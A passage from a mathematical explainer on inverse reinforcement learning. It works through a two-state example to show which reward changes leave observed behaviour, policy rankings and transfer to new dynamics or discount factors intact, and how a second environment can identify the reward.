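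Data from an optimal agent that skips some of its optimal actions are not enough to determine which policies are optimal. Skalse and Abate prove this for every way of breaking ties, and the two-state environment illustrates the argument. The best actions in each state are "stay", "switch" or both, which gives nine combinations, and each combination is the full set of best actions for some reward. Suppose the agent takes only some of its best actions under one reward. Those actions are the full set of best actions under another reward. If the agent takes all of them under that second reward, the two rewards produce the same data but have different optimal policies. If it skips some there too, the argument repeats with a smaller set, and it must end because the sets cannot shrink forever.

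The zero reward, for instance, can fit such an agent, but a planner optimising it might just as well stay in A.

Fewer changes to the reward are harmless when it is used to compute a soft-optimal policy. Skalse (2025), in a doctoral thesis also titled *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proves that the action probabilities in a state stay the same only if all the $Q$ values there shift by the same number. Shaping shifts them equally, and redistribution doesn't change them.

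Rescaling the reward changes how a soft-optimal agent behaves. At temperature 1, doubling the true reward raises the probability of switching in A from 0.59 to 0.70 and that of staying in B from 0.79 to 0.95. A strictly optimal agent behaves the same at either scale, so an observer who has only seen a strictly optimal agent cannot predict what a soft-optimal agent with the same reward would do.

### Ranking all policies

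A planner may need to compare policies that are not optimal. The usual score of a policy is its value averaged over the states where the agent may start. If the agent starts in state $s$ with probability $\mu_0(s)$, the score is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_s\mu_0(s)\,V^{\pi}(s).$$

Shaping lowers the value of every policy from state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, so the new score is

$$J'(\pi)=\sum_s\mu_0(s)\big[V^{\pi}(s)-\Phi(s)\big]=J(\pi)-\sum_s\mu_0(s)\,\Phi(s).$$

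The last sum does not involve the policy. Every score moves by the same amount, and the ranking survives.

The look-alike reward comes from a potential of −6 in A and 0 in B, so every score should rise by 3 if the agent starts in each state half the time. The table shows this increase and also includes a reward that equals the true one except for a penalty of 100 for staying in A.

| Policy | Score, true reward | Score, look-alike reward | Score, staying in A costs 100 |
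|---|---|---|---|
| Switch in A, stay in B | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Stay in A, stay in B | 1 | 4 | −99 |
| The observed soft-optimal policy | 0.96 | 3.96 | −31.6 |
| Switch in A, switch in B | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Stay in A, switch in B | 0 | 3 | −150 |

The reward in the last column has the right optimal policy, so it fits a strictly optimal agent. But it ranks always switching above always staying, which reverses the true reward's ranking.

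Skalse and Abate prove that shaping, redistribution and positive scaling, alone or combined, are the only reward changes that preserve the ranking of all policies. An observer can therefore always recover the ranking from a soft-optimal agent's behaviour, even without knowing the temperature, because a wrong temperature only rescales the fitted rewards.

A strictly optimal agent's behaviour is almost never enough to determine how its reward ranks policies. In the two-state environment, an observer can learn at most which of the nine combinations of best actions is correct. There are infinitely many possible rankings, so some rewards that rank policies differently must produce the same data. The only environments where this cannot happen have one state and two actions.

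The criterion requires a guarantee for every possible reward, so data that fail it may still determine how policies rank for some rewards. Skalse and Abate give the example of one state with three actions, two of which are optimal. The third must then be worse, and a policy ranks lower the more often it takes that action. If only one action is optimal, the observer can't tell how the other two compare and so can't rank all policies.

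### When the planner falls short of the optimum

In a state with three actions whose true rewards are 1, 0.9 and −100, an optimal agent always takes the first. Rewards of 1, 0 and 0.9 also fit this behaviour, and a perfect planner loses nothing by using them because the first action is still the best.

If the planner takes its best action 95 per cent of the time and its second-best action otherwise, it averages 0.995 per step with the true rewards. With the fitted rewards it averages −4.05, because its second-best action is then the one with a true reward of −100. A planner that follows the soft-optimal policy for the fitted rewards at temperature 1 does much worse, because it takes that action about 40 per cent of the time.

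The fitted reward passes the test for computing an optimal policy, but this planner doesn't compute one. Skalse and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning algorithms often aren't guaranteed to find the global optimum, so they suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking of policies.

Shaping and redistribution preserve the gaps between policies' scores as well as their ranking, so a policy that falls 0.1 short of the best under the fitted reward also falls 0.1 short under the true one. Positive scaling keeps the gaps in proportion. A learning algorithm may still end up with a different policy depending on which fitting reward it is given. Designers use shaping because it changes how a learner explores, and this can change which policy the learner has reached if it stops early. But if the fitted reward differs from the true one only by shaping, the learner's final policy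 falls equally far short of the best policy under both.

### Reading off how much the agent values a state

Someone who studies an animal or a customer may care less about policies than about which situations the agent prefers. Shaping and other optimality-preserving changes are harmful here because they can make a state look arbitrarily good or bad while remaining consistent with the agent's behaviour. Redistribution is harmless because the value of a state depends only on average rewards.

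The observer can still work out how much the agent would lose by taking a particular action in a particular state. If the agent switches in B instead of staying, and acts optimally afterwards, it loses 1.5 under both the true reward and the look-alike. Shaping changes the value of both actions by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. The observer can therefore tell which action the agent prefers in B and by how much, but not whether it would rather be in B than in A.

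Reading off the immediate reward is harder still, because any change to the reward function changes the answer. Skalse and Abate distinguish between using an inferred reward to imitate an agent, where it need not match the agent's real preferences, and using it to understand the agent, where it must match them as closely as possible. A reward that works well for imitation can therefore be badly misleading about the agent's motives.

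### Comparing the rewards of two agents

Suppose an analyst infers a reward for each of two agents in the same environment and wants to know whether the agents have similar goals. Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't work, because the true reward and the look-alike differ by 6 for switching in A even though both could have come from the same agent. The difference would be a poor guide even if the analyst knew both rewards exactly. Multiplying a reward by a thousand changes its values greatly without changing how it ranks policies, and negating a tiny reward changes its values only slightly but reverses the ranking.

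The remedy is to remove shaping, redistribution and scale before comparing. Skalse and Abate describe a family of distances called STARC, for "standardised reward comparison", which do this in three steps. The analyst picks any policy $\pi$, uses the same one for both rewards, and replaces each reward $r(s,a)$, already averaged over next states, by

$$c(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')-V^{\pi}(s).$$

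This gives the same result for any two rewards that differ only by shaping and redistribution. The next step divides each result by its overall size to remove the scale, and the last step measures the distance between the scaled results.

With the policy "switch in A, stay in B", both the true reward and the look-alike become −0.5 for staying in A, −1.5 for switching in B, and 0 for the other two actions, so the distance between them is zero. For the reward that penalises staying in A by 100, the value for staying in A becomes −100.5 and the other values stay the same. If size is the square root of the sum of squares, and distance is half the straight-line distance so that it runs from 0 to 1, this reward is 0.58 from the true one. Strictly optimal agents with these two rewards would behave identically, so the analyst could not tell from their behaviour that their goals differ this much.

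A STARC distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way. Skalse and Abate also prove that, up to constant factors, the distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from using one reward to choose between policies when the other is the true reward. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small.

Removing the scale prevents an analyst from telling which of two agents wants something more, but the analyst could tell this from behaviour alone only by knowing both agents' temperatures.

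### Which data are enough for an optimal policy

The criterion applies to any source of data about a reward, not only observed behaviour. Another popular source is comparisons, in which a person looks at two trajectories (records of states and actions) and picks the better one. Skalse and colleagues work out how much about the reward would remain ambiguous even with unlimited data from several such sources.

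| Data | Changes the data cannot detect | Enough for an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact discounted totals of whole trajectories | Shaping with zero potential in every start state | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential in every start state | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | None that affect possible moves | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of trajectory fragments | Positive scaling and, in some environments, any change that keeps zero at zero and the rewards in order | Not always |
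| Preferences between lotteries over whole trajectories | Positive scaling, and shaping with equal potential in every start state | Yes |

Data about whole trajectories also don't determine the rewards for moves the agent can never reach from its start states. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the planner starts from the same states.

They find that in a fixed environment, most data sources are good enough for computing and using an optimal policy, including trajectories from soft-optimal agents, Boltzmann-rational agents, and optimal agents that use all their optimal actions. For an optimal agent, this holds only in the states it visits, so a planner can't rely on the fitted reward if it accidentally enters another state.

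The exception is noiseless comparisons, which is surprising, because a judge who never errs seems better than one who sometimes does. The explanation lies in how the theory models errors. It assumes that the judge prefers trajectory 2, with discounted total $G_2$, to trajectory 1, with total $G_1$, with probability

$$\frac{\exp(\beta G_2)}{\exp(\beta G_1)+\exp(\beta G_2)},$$

where a higher $\beta$ means fewer errors. The judge then errs more often when the totals are close, so the frequency of errors reveals the size of the difference. If $\beta=1$ and the judge prefers one step of staying in B to an empty trajectory 73 per cent of the time, the reward for that step must be $\log(0.73/0.27)\approx 1$. Skalse and colleagues warn that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited repetitions of each comparison. Judges whose errors follow some other pattern may not reveal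 the sizes at all.

A judge who compares trajectories without error reveals only the order of their total rewards, which in a stochastic environment is not enough to choose between a safe action and a risky one. Suppose the agent makes one choice, after which all rewards are zero. The safe action gives 1, and the risky one gives 3 or 0 with equal probability, so the risky action is better because it averages 1.5. Changing the 3 to 1.5 preserves every comparison of trajectories, but the risky action now averages only 0.75, so the safe one is better.

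This problem does not arise in a deterministic environment, because each action sequence leads to one known trajectory, and the best plan is the sequence that leads to the best trajectory. In a stochastic environment, the observer can ask the judge to compare lotteries over trajectories. Someone who prefers an even chance of 3 or 0 to a certain 1 reveals something about the size of the rewards as well as their order. With enough such answers, the observer learns the reward up to changes that preserve the ranking of all policies from the same start states.

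## Why a reward fitted in one environment can fail in another

The guarantees so far hold only in the environment that produced the data. If the dynamics change, the look-alike reward of the two-state environment can give the wrong plan, even with the same discount factor. Its difference from the true reward looks like potential shaping, but it does not quite meet the conditions of the telescoping argument that makes shaping safe. That argument never uses the dynamics, so a reward that met its conditions would give the right plan under any dynamics, as long as the discount factor stayed the same.

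### The old dynamics inside the fitted reward

Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to each step, where $s'$ is the state the agent actually reaches. If an action starts to lead somewhere else, this term changes too. A fitted reward $r(s,a)$ has no place for $s'$, so, as in the formula of Cao and colleagues, it contains an average instead:

$$\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

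The average runs over the states the action used to lead to, and it keeps its old value when the dynamics change.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) shows how this failure arises under deterministic dynamics. If action $a$ leads from $s$ to $T(s,a)$ in the original environment, the reward $r(s,a)+\gamma\Phi(T(s,a))-\Phi(s)$ is a shaped version of $r$ there, but it no longer is in an environment where the same action leads to a different state.

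The size of the resulting error is easy to work out. Let $T'$ be the new dynamics, and add and subtract the average that would be correct under them. The fitted reward is then

$$r(s,a)+\Big[\gamma\sum_{s'}T'(s'|s,a)\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\Big]+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[T(s'|s,a)-T'(s'|s,a)\big]\Phi(s').$$

The first bracket is proper shaping in the new environment and does no harm. The last term is the error, and a planner acts as if it were part of the true reward. The error is zero for any action whose effects haven't changed, and zero everywhere if the potential is constant. Otherwise it grows in proportion to the potential, and the observed policy doesn't limit how large the potential can be.

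### When two actions swap effects

Suppose the two actions swap effects in A, so that "stay" moves the agent to B and "switch" leaves it in A. State B works as before, and the discount factor is still 0.5. This same change earlier made an imitator starting in A fail.

The table compares the fitted look-alike reward with a version that applies the same shaping to the state the agent actually reaches. Each total is for an agent that takes the action once and then acts optimally for that reward.

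| State | Action | Now leads to | Fitted reward | Total | Reward shaped by actual next state | Total | Total under true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | B | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| A | switch | A | 6 | 12 | 3 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| B | stay | B | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | switch | A | −3 | 3 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the fitted reward, the planner chooses "switch" in both states. It leaves B and then loops in A, where the true reward is always 0. Under the true reward, this plan is therefore worth 0 from either state, while the best plan is worth 1 from A and 2 from B. The imitator does better than the planner because it stays in B when it starts there, and collects 2.

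The potential behind the look-alike is −6 in A and 0 in B, so in A the error term is +3 for "switch" and −3 for "stay". The fitted reward still gives 6 for "switch" in A because that action used to lead out of A. The version that depends on the actual next state gives 6 for whichever action leaves A, and it yields the right plan. Its best totals, 7 from A and 2 from B, are the true totals plus the 6 and 0 that shaping adds.

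Not every fitting reward fails here. Every reward on the soft-optimal agent's list comes from adding $p$ to the value of A and $q$ to the value of B, and the plan depends only on $p-q$:

- From −6 to 2/3, the correct plan is optimal.
- Between 2/3 and 4, the planner stays in B if it starts there but never leaves A.
- Above 4, it also abandons B. The look-alike has $p-q=6$.

The reward $\log\pi(a|s)$, which comes from setting the value function to zero, has $p-q\approx0.70$ and falls just outside the safe range. Under this reward, looping in A is worth −1.07 and moving to B is worth −1.11, so a planner that starts in A stays there. Fu and colleagues call a reward of this kind "entangled", because it scores each action by how good it was for the expert in the training environment. In several of their experiments, such a reward encouraged copying the expert and failed to produce good behaviour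 after the environment changed.

### When the discount factor changes

Computing the shaping term from the actual next state fixes the first failure, but not one caused by a new discount factor. The shaping terms telescope only if they use the same discount factor as the planner. Otherwise, the potential added at one step doesn't cancel the potential subtracted at the next.

Under the original dynamics, raising the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.9 makes a planner using the look-alike reward settle in A. Under that reward, staying in A forever is worth $3/(1-0.9)=30$. From B, switching to A is worth $-3+0.9\times30=24$, while staying in B for one more step before switching is worth $1+0.9\times24=22.6$. Switching out of A is worth $6+0.9\times24=27.6$, which is less than the 30 from staying. The planner earns a true total of 0, while the best plan is worth 9 starting from A and 10 starting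 from B.

With unchanged dynamics and a new discount factor $\gamma'$, the error term becomes

$$(\gamma-\gamma')\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,\Phi(s').$$

Here it equals $(0.5-0.9)\times(-6)=2.4$ for every move that ends in A. The more patient planner gains this amount each time it gives up 3 now for 6 one step later, and the gain is larger than the true reward of 1 per step in B.

Even a small change in the discount factor can make a fitted reward give the wrong plan. The look-alike gives the right plan up to a discount factor of 0.6. But a reward that adds 60 rather than 6 to the value of A fits the observed behaviour just as well, and at a discount factor of 0.51 it makes a planner that starts in A stay there.

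Skalse and Abate give a three-state version of the argument. An agent can go from its starting state to a final state directly or through an intermediate state. Adding $\gamma X$ to the reward for entering the intermediate state and subtracting $X$ from the reward for leaving it doesn't change the value of either route at discount factor $\gamma$. At a different discount factor $\gamma'$, it changes the value of the indirect route by $(\gamma-\gamma')X$, so a large enough $X$ of the right sign reverses any preference between the routes.

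The problem is provably general. If potential shaping leaves the observed behaviour unchanged, a reward fitted to that behaviour is not guaranteed to produce an optimal policy at any other discount factor, except in environments where the agent's actions never affect which state comes next. A STARC distance computed at the new discount factor measures how far apart two rewards are. Whatever the observed behaviour, the largest distance between rewards that fit it is 1, the maximum possible. This is a worst case over rewards of unlimited size, and a typical fitting reward may do much better.

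### Rewards on next states

Even a reward $R(s,a,s')$ fitted from the start can fail when the dynamics change. Shaping by the actual next state survives the change, which is a reason to fit this form, but next-state redistribution preserves the average reward only under the old dynamics.

Skalse and colleagues prove how much freedom this leaves. Take any true reward $R_1$, any old and new dynamics $T$ and $T'$, and any function $L(s,a)$. There is then a reward $R_2$ that satisfies

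$$\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)R_2(s,a,s')=\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)R_1(s,a,s')$$

for every state and action, and

$$\sum_{s'}T'(s'|s,a)R_2(s,a,s')=L(s,a)$$

wherever the dynamics have changed. The first equation makes $R_2$ indistinguishable from $R_1$ in the old environment. The second lets its expected reward in the new environment be anything at all for every action whose effects have changed.

In the proof, the unknowns for a given state and action are the rewards for each possible next state, which must satisfy two linear equations. Two such equations have a solution unless the coefficients of one are a multiple of the coefficients of the other. Here the coefficients are probabilities that add to 1, so one set can be a multiple of the other only if the two are equal, and by assumption they differ.

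Suppose that switching out of A used to succeed 80% of the time and now succeeds 90% of the time, and that the true reward is 0 either way. A reward of −20 for success and 80 for failure averages 0 under the old dynamics and −10 under the new ones. More generally, a reward of $2L$ for success and $-8L$ for failure averages 0 under the old dynamics and $L$ under the new ones, for any $L$. If the success rate rises only to 81%, producing an average of $L$ requires rewards of $20L$ and $-80L$. A smaller change in the dynamics needs larger rewards to produce the same error, and the theorem allows rewards of any size. If an analyst knew that all rewards lay between −10 and 10, a move from 80% to 81% could change the expected reward by at most 0.2.

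The observer is worse off when the actions in A swap effects. Neither move now possible in A was possible before, so the old data don't constrain the reward for either.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that no data source computable from a $Q$-function can guarantee that the learned reward transfers to an environment with different dynamics. Such sources include the behavior of soft-optimal, Boltzmann-rational and optimal agents. The result applies, for example, to a reward learned in a simulator that differs slightly from the real world. They add that when the two environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias.

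Skalse and Abate again show that the distance between two reward functions that both fit in training can reach the maximum, even if the dynamics of the two environments differ in only one state. They illustrate this with a grid whose floor is slippery in training, so that a move to the right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. In the new environment, every move goes straight. One reward function gives 1 for any step towards the right and −1 for any step towards the left. Another could give −1 for a straight step right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery floor, both average 1 for choosing "right", −1 for "left" and 0 for "up" or "down". In the new environment, the first gives a higher reward for moving right and the second for moving left.

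### What restricting the reward can do

The theorem applies only when the reward can vary with the next state. If the reward has the form $r(s,a)$, redistribution cannot change it, so the error comes only from the potential, which has far fewer free parameters. In an environment with ten states and four actions, if the effects of every action change in every state, the theorem allows all 40 expected rewards to take any value. With $r(s,a)$, ten potential values determine all 40 errors, and raising every potential value equally changes nothing when only the dynamics differ. The look-alike's failures show that even this smaller freedom is enough to ruin a plan.

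If an agent cares about outcomes, an $r(s,a)$ identified perfectly in one environment can be wrong in another. Suppose the agent values a successful switch at 1 and a failed one at 0. When switching works 80% of the time, its expected reward for switching is 0.8. If the success rate rises to 90%, the expected reward rises to 0.9, but the stored $r(s,a)$ is still 0.8.

Fu and colleagues use rewards that depend only on the current state. They call a reward "disentangled" for a set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in the set. A state-only reward that fits in one environment is disentangled for all dynamics if the true reward also depends only on the state and the environment's dynamics meet a technical condition that lets the analyst separate functions of the current state from functions of the next state.

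This is a strong result, but its assumption is false in the two-state environment. Equal rewards for both actions would require $p=q$ in A and $q-p=2$ in B, so no state-only reward fits the soft-optimal agent.

Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that any reward disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. Potential shaping is a counterexample when rewards can depend on the next state, which their statement allows. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to a state-only reward preserves the optimal policy under all dynamics but makes the reward depend on the next state. When the true reward is state-only, the converse holds for rewards of the form $r(s,a)$, because such a reward would have to contain the expected value of $\Phi(s')$, which varies with $T$ unless $\Phi$ is constant.

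### Transfer in one direction only

Some environments reveal more about a reward than others, so a reward fitted in one environment may work in a second, even if a reward fitted in the second fails in the first. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) show this with two small gridworlds in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. Machine teaching means choosing examples from which a learner will infer a given target, here a reward. Each cell is white or gray, and the reward is a weighted sum of these two features, so the learner only has to find two weights. The gridworlds share the true weights but differ in layout and in the position of the terminal cell.

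Weights fit a layout if they make the optimal demonstrations in that layout optimal. All the weights that fit the first layout also fit the second, but some that fit the second fail in the first. Teaching in the first layout therefore prepares the learner for both, while teaching only in the second can leave it with a reward that fails in the first.

A simpler pair of layouts shows how this can happen. Suppose entering a white cell carries a penalty of 1, entering a gray cell carries a penalty of 5, and there is no discounting. In the first layout, the agent can cross one gray cell or take a detour through three white ones. It takes the detour, which shows that the gray penalty is at least 3. In the second, it can cross one gray cell or one white cell. It chooses white, which shows only that the gray penalty is at least 1. A learner trained in the second layout might infer a gray penalty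 of 2 and then cross the gray cell in the first, for a true penalty of 5 instead of 3. A learner trained in the first layout would infer a penalty of at least 3, which also gives the right route in the second.

Potential shaping plays no part in this example because two weights determine the reward, and they mean the same thing everywhere. The sets that Larian and colleagues define allow ties between actions, so zero weights fit every layout. A learner that picked zero weights would have no reason to take the demonstrated route in either gridworld. The one-way transfer is therefore reliable only for weights that make the demonstrated actions strictly better than the alternatives.

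To see whether the pair was unusual, they sampled 200 layouts of two by three cells, 40 for each number of gray cells from one to five, with the terminal cell placed at random. Some layouts confined the weights to a thin wedge, while others, typically those with more gray cells, left a much larger region. This supports the claim that layouts differ widely in how tightly they constrain the weights, but it doesn't measure how often a reward taught in one layout would lead to a bad plan in another.

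Larian and colleagues also prove that the reward weights can remain ambiguous after unlimited feedback in one environment, even if the teacher may compare any two trajectories. Each trajectory has a discounted count of every feature, and comparing two trajectories gives information about the weights only along the difference between their counts. If the second environment has a difference that is not a combination of differences in the first, some change to the weights affects no comparison in the first but affects one in the second. A large enough change reverses that comparison. The comparison may be between two poor trajectories, in which case the optimal policy stays the same. The theorem therefore proves that the weights remain ambiguous, but not that a planner would perform worse. It also implies that observing the second environment would provide information that no amount of further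 data from the first could.

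## Adding a second environment or discount factor

When an observer watches a soft-optimal agent in one environment, every choice of value function gives a different reward that fits the agent's behavior. A second environment with the same true reward gives a second set of fitting rewards. The true reward is in both sets, but they may have little else in common. In the two-state environment, watching the agent at discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 rules out the look-alike reward and leaves only the true reward and those that differ from it by a constant.

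### Two expressions for one reward

Suppose two soft-optimal agents have the same reward and the same known temperature $\lambda$, but face different dynamics, different discount factors, or both. The first agent has policy $\pi$ and soft value function $v$, and the second has $\tilde\pi$ and $\tilde v$. The formula for fitting rewards applies to each agent, so the reward has two expressions:

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,v(s'),$$

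$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\tilde\pi(a|s)+\tilde v(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde T(s'|s,a)\,\tilde v(s').$$

Subtracting one from the other removes the reward:

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\tilde\pi(a|s)}=\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,v(s')-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde T(s'|s,a)\,\tilde v(s')-\big(v(s)-\tilde v(s)\big).$$

(Cao and colleagues print this equation with $v$ instead of $\tilde v$ in the second sum.) The observer knows the left side from the two policies. The right side is linear in the unknowns, which are the values of $v$ and $\tilde v$ at each state. Each state-action pair gives one such equation. If the observer can solve these equations for $v$, substituting it into the first expression gives the reward.

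Whether the equations have a single solution depends on the two environments. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if the condition

$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde T(s'|s,a)\,\tilde w(s')\quad\text{for all } s,a$$

holds only when at least one of the functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ is constant. The left side is the change in the reward from adding $w$ to the first agent's value function, and the right side is the change from adding $\tilde w$ to the second agent's. If two non-constant functions satisfy the condition, they describe a change in the reward that affects neither agent's behaviour.

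Constant functions always satisfy this condition. If we add $c$ to all the first agent's values and $c(1-\gamma)/(1-\tilde\gamma)$ to all the second's, every reward changes by $(1-\gamma)c$ in both cases. Rolland and colleagues show that if one of the two functions is constant, the other must be too.

Cao and colleagues prove that for a value-distinguishing pair of environments, either no reward fits both policies or exactly one does, up to a constant. The proof uses the fact that any two solutions of a linear system differ by a solution of the same system with zeros on the left, which is the condition above. If only constants satisfy that condition, $v$ is known up to a constant, and so is the reward.

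Some reward always fits the behavior in a single environment, but with two environments there may not be one that fits both. When none does, the observer learns that something is wrong. In the two-state environment, a soft-optimal agent's log odds of switching in A plus its log odds of switching in B equal the two switching rewards minus the two staying rewards, whatever the discount factor. If this sum differs between two agents, they don't share a reward, or at least one of them is not soft-optimal at the assumed temperature.

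### The two-state environment at two discount factors

The table gives the soft-optimal policies at temperature 1 for the true reward and the look-alike.

| Reward | Action | Probability at discount factor 0.5 | Probability at discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Switch in A | 0.586 | 0.665 |
| True | Stay in B | 0.794 | 0.844 |
| Look-alike | Switch in A | 0.586 | 0.094 |
| Look-alike | Stay in B | 0.794 | 0.220 |

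With a discount factor of 0.5, the two rewards produce the same behaviour. At 0.9, an agent with the true reward goes to B more readily because the rewards there now count for more. An agent with the look-alike reward mostly settles in A, as the planner with that reward did at 0.9.

An observer who sees only the two policies for the true reward can recover it by hand. Let $D_1$ be the soft value of B minus that of A at discount factor 0.5, and $D_2$ the same difference at 0.9. In A, the log odds of switching are 0.348 at 0.5 and 0.686 at 0.9. Both equal the difference between the two immediate rewards in A plus the discounted difference in value, so

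$$0.9\,D_2-0.5\,D_1=0.686-0.348=0.338.$$

The rewards for staying give a second equation. Staying in a state keeps the agent there, so the reward for it is $\log\pi(\text{stay}|s)+(1-\gamma)v(s)$. Subtracting the expression for A from the one for B gives the same quantity at each discount factor:

$$r(B,\text{stay})-r(A,\text{stay})=0.652+0.5\,D_1=0.924+0.1\,D_2.$$

Adding the two equations gives $0.8\,D_2=0.610$, so $D_2$ is about 0.76 and $D_1$ about 0.70. Staying in B therefore earns 1.00 more than either staying in A or switching from B. The two actions in A earn the same reward, since the discounted value difference accounts for the whole 0.348. If the observer sets the reward for staying in A to 0, they recover the true reward.

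### The rank test

Checking the definition of a value-distinguishing pair directly would mean searching over all functions on the states. Rolland and colleagues observe that it is hard to verify in this form, and replace it with an equivalent condition that a computer can check. For each action $a$, write the dynamics as a matrix $T_a$ whose rows are the current states and whose columns are the next states. Then stack the following blocks for all $k$ actions:

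$$M=\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and the superscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two environments. The matrix has one row for every state and action and $2|S|$ columns, where $|S|$ is the number of states. Its rank is the number of rows that are linearly independent, which is the number of separate constraints that the two policies place on the two value functions. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if

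$$\operatorname{rank} M=2|S|-1.$$

The rank can't reach $2|S|$, because the condition always has constant solutions for $w$ and $\tilde w$. If the rank is below $2|S|-1$, the reward still has $2|S|-\operatorname{rank}M$ free parameters, including the constant. Observing the same environment twice gives a rank of $|S|$ and leaves $|S|$ free parameters, the same number as observing it once.

For the two-state environment at discount factors 0.5 and 0.9, with rows in the order stay in A, stay in B, switch in A, switch in B, the matrix is

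$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0&0.1&0\\0&0.5&0&0.1\\1&-0.5&1&-0.9\\-0.5&1&-0.9&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Subtracting twice the first row from the third and adding the second leaves $(0,0,0.8,-0.8)$. Adding the first row to the fourth and subtracting twice the second leaves $(0,0,-0.8,0.8)$, the negative of that row. The rank is therefore 3, which equals $2\times2-1$, so the reward is identified up to a constant.

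The swap of the two actions in A, which ruined the plan based on the look-alike reward, is just as informative. With the discount factor kept at 0.5, the matrix is now

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0&1&-0.5\\0&0.5&0&0.5\\1&-0.5&0.5&0\\-0.5&1&-0.5&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and its rank is again 3. To see why, suppose that adding $p$ and $q$ to the first agent's values of A and B changes the reward in the same way as adding $p'$ and $q'$ to the second agent's. Nothing has changed in B, so the two rewards there require $q'=q$ and then $p'=p$. The reward for "stay" in A changes by $p/2$ according to the old dynamics and by $p-q/2$ according to the new ones. These are equal only if $p=q$, which adds a constant to the reward.

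The agents' behaviour shows the same thing. After the swap, an agent with the true reward chooses "stay" on 59 per cent of its visits to A, while an agent with the look-alike reward does so on less than 0.1 per cent.

The test uses the dynamics and the discount factors but not the policies, so an analyst can check whether a proposed pair of environments would be informative enough before collecting any demonstrations. If it isn't, a third environment may help. It adds one block of columns and a new set of rows to the matrix, and the reward is identified up to a constant if the rank reaches $3|S|-1$. If the dynamics are only estimated, small errors can change the rank, so the test needs a safety margin.

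The published pseudocode of Rolland and colleagues needs two corrections. It solves for the values by inverting $A^{\top}A$, where $A$ is the stacked matrix with one block of columns negated. This inverse doesn't exist when $A$ has rank $2|S|-1$, so the implementation has to use a pseudoinverse or set one of the values to zero. The pseudocode also reverses the signs of both value terms when it computes the reward. The formula for fitting rewards has the correct signs.

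### When only the discount factor changes

Two agents in the same environment may differ only in how patient they are. The abstract of Cao and colleagues says that demonstrations under two distinct discount factors are enough to recover the reward up to a constant. That is not true of every environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that two different discount factors suffice if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}T_{a_1}-T_{a_2}\\ \vdots\\ T_{a_1}-T_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=|S|-1.$$

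The discount factors themselves don't appear in the condition, so any two different ones do equally well when the observer knows the policies exactly.

The condition requires the actions to differ enough in where they lead. To see how it arises, suppose that functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ describe a change in the reward that affects neither agent's behaviour. With the same dynamics in both environments, the condition for such a pair rearranges to

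$$w-\tilde w=T_a(\gamma_1w-\gamma_2\tilde w)\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the function $u=\gamma_1w-\gamma_2\tilde w$ must have the same expected value at the next step whichever action the agent takes. If only constant functions have this property, then $u$ is a constant $c$, and $w-\tilde w=c$ as well. These two equations make both $w$ and $\tilde w$ constant, so the reward is identified up to a constant. If some non-constant $u$ has this property, the corresponding equations have a non-constant solution, and further ambiguity remains.

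In the two-state environment, "stay" and "switch" lead to different states from both A and B, so the stacked matrix has rank 1, as required.

Identification can fail with only three states. A courier starts at a depot and drives to a northern or southern town. From either town, both actions lead back to the depot. The actions differ only at the depot, so $T_{\text{north}}-T_{\text{south}}$ has one nonzero row, and its rank is 1 instead of 2. The full matrix $M$ has rank 4 instead of 5, which leaves one free number besides the constant.

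Some ambiguity remains because the courier is at the depot on every other step, whatever they choose. We could add 10 to the reward for every action at the depot and subtract 7 from the reward for every action in a town without changing the courier's choices at any discount factor. The observer can learn from the two discount factors whether the courier drives north for the drive itself or for what awaits in the northern town, but not whether they would rather be in a town or at the depot. If a new rule allowed couriers to stay where they are, the observer couldn't predict what this one would do.

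Changing the dynamics would resolve this ambiguity. Suppose that in a second environment "south" works as before, but "north" leaves the courier where they are. $M$ now has rank 5, even if the discount factor is the same as in the first environment. The courier can now choose how often to be at the depot, so their behavior shows how the rewards there compare with those in the towns.

When every action has a certain outcome, an analyst can check the discount-only condition by drawing a graph in which a line joins two states if the agent can reach both in one step from some common state. Two discount factors identify the reward up to a constant exactly when this graph is connected. In the courier example, a line joins the two towns because the courier can reach both from the depot, but no line joins the depot to either town, so the condition fails.

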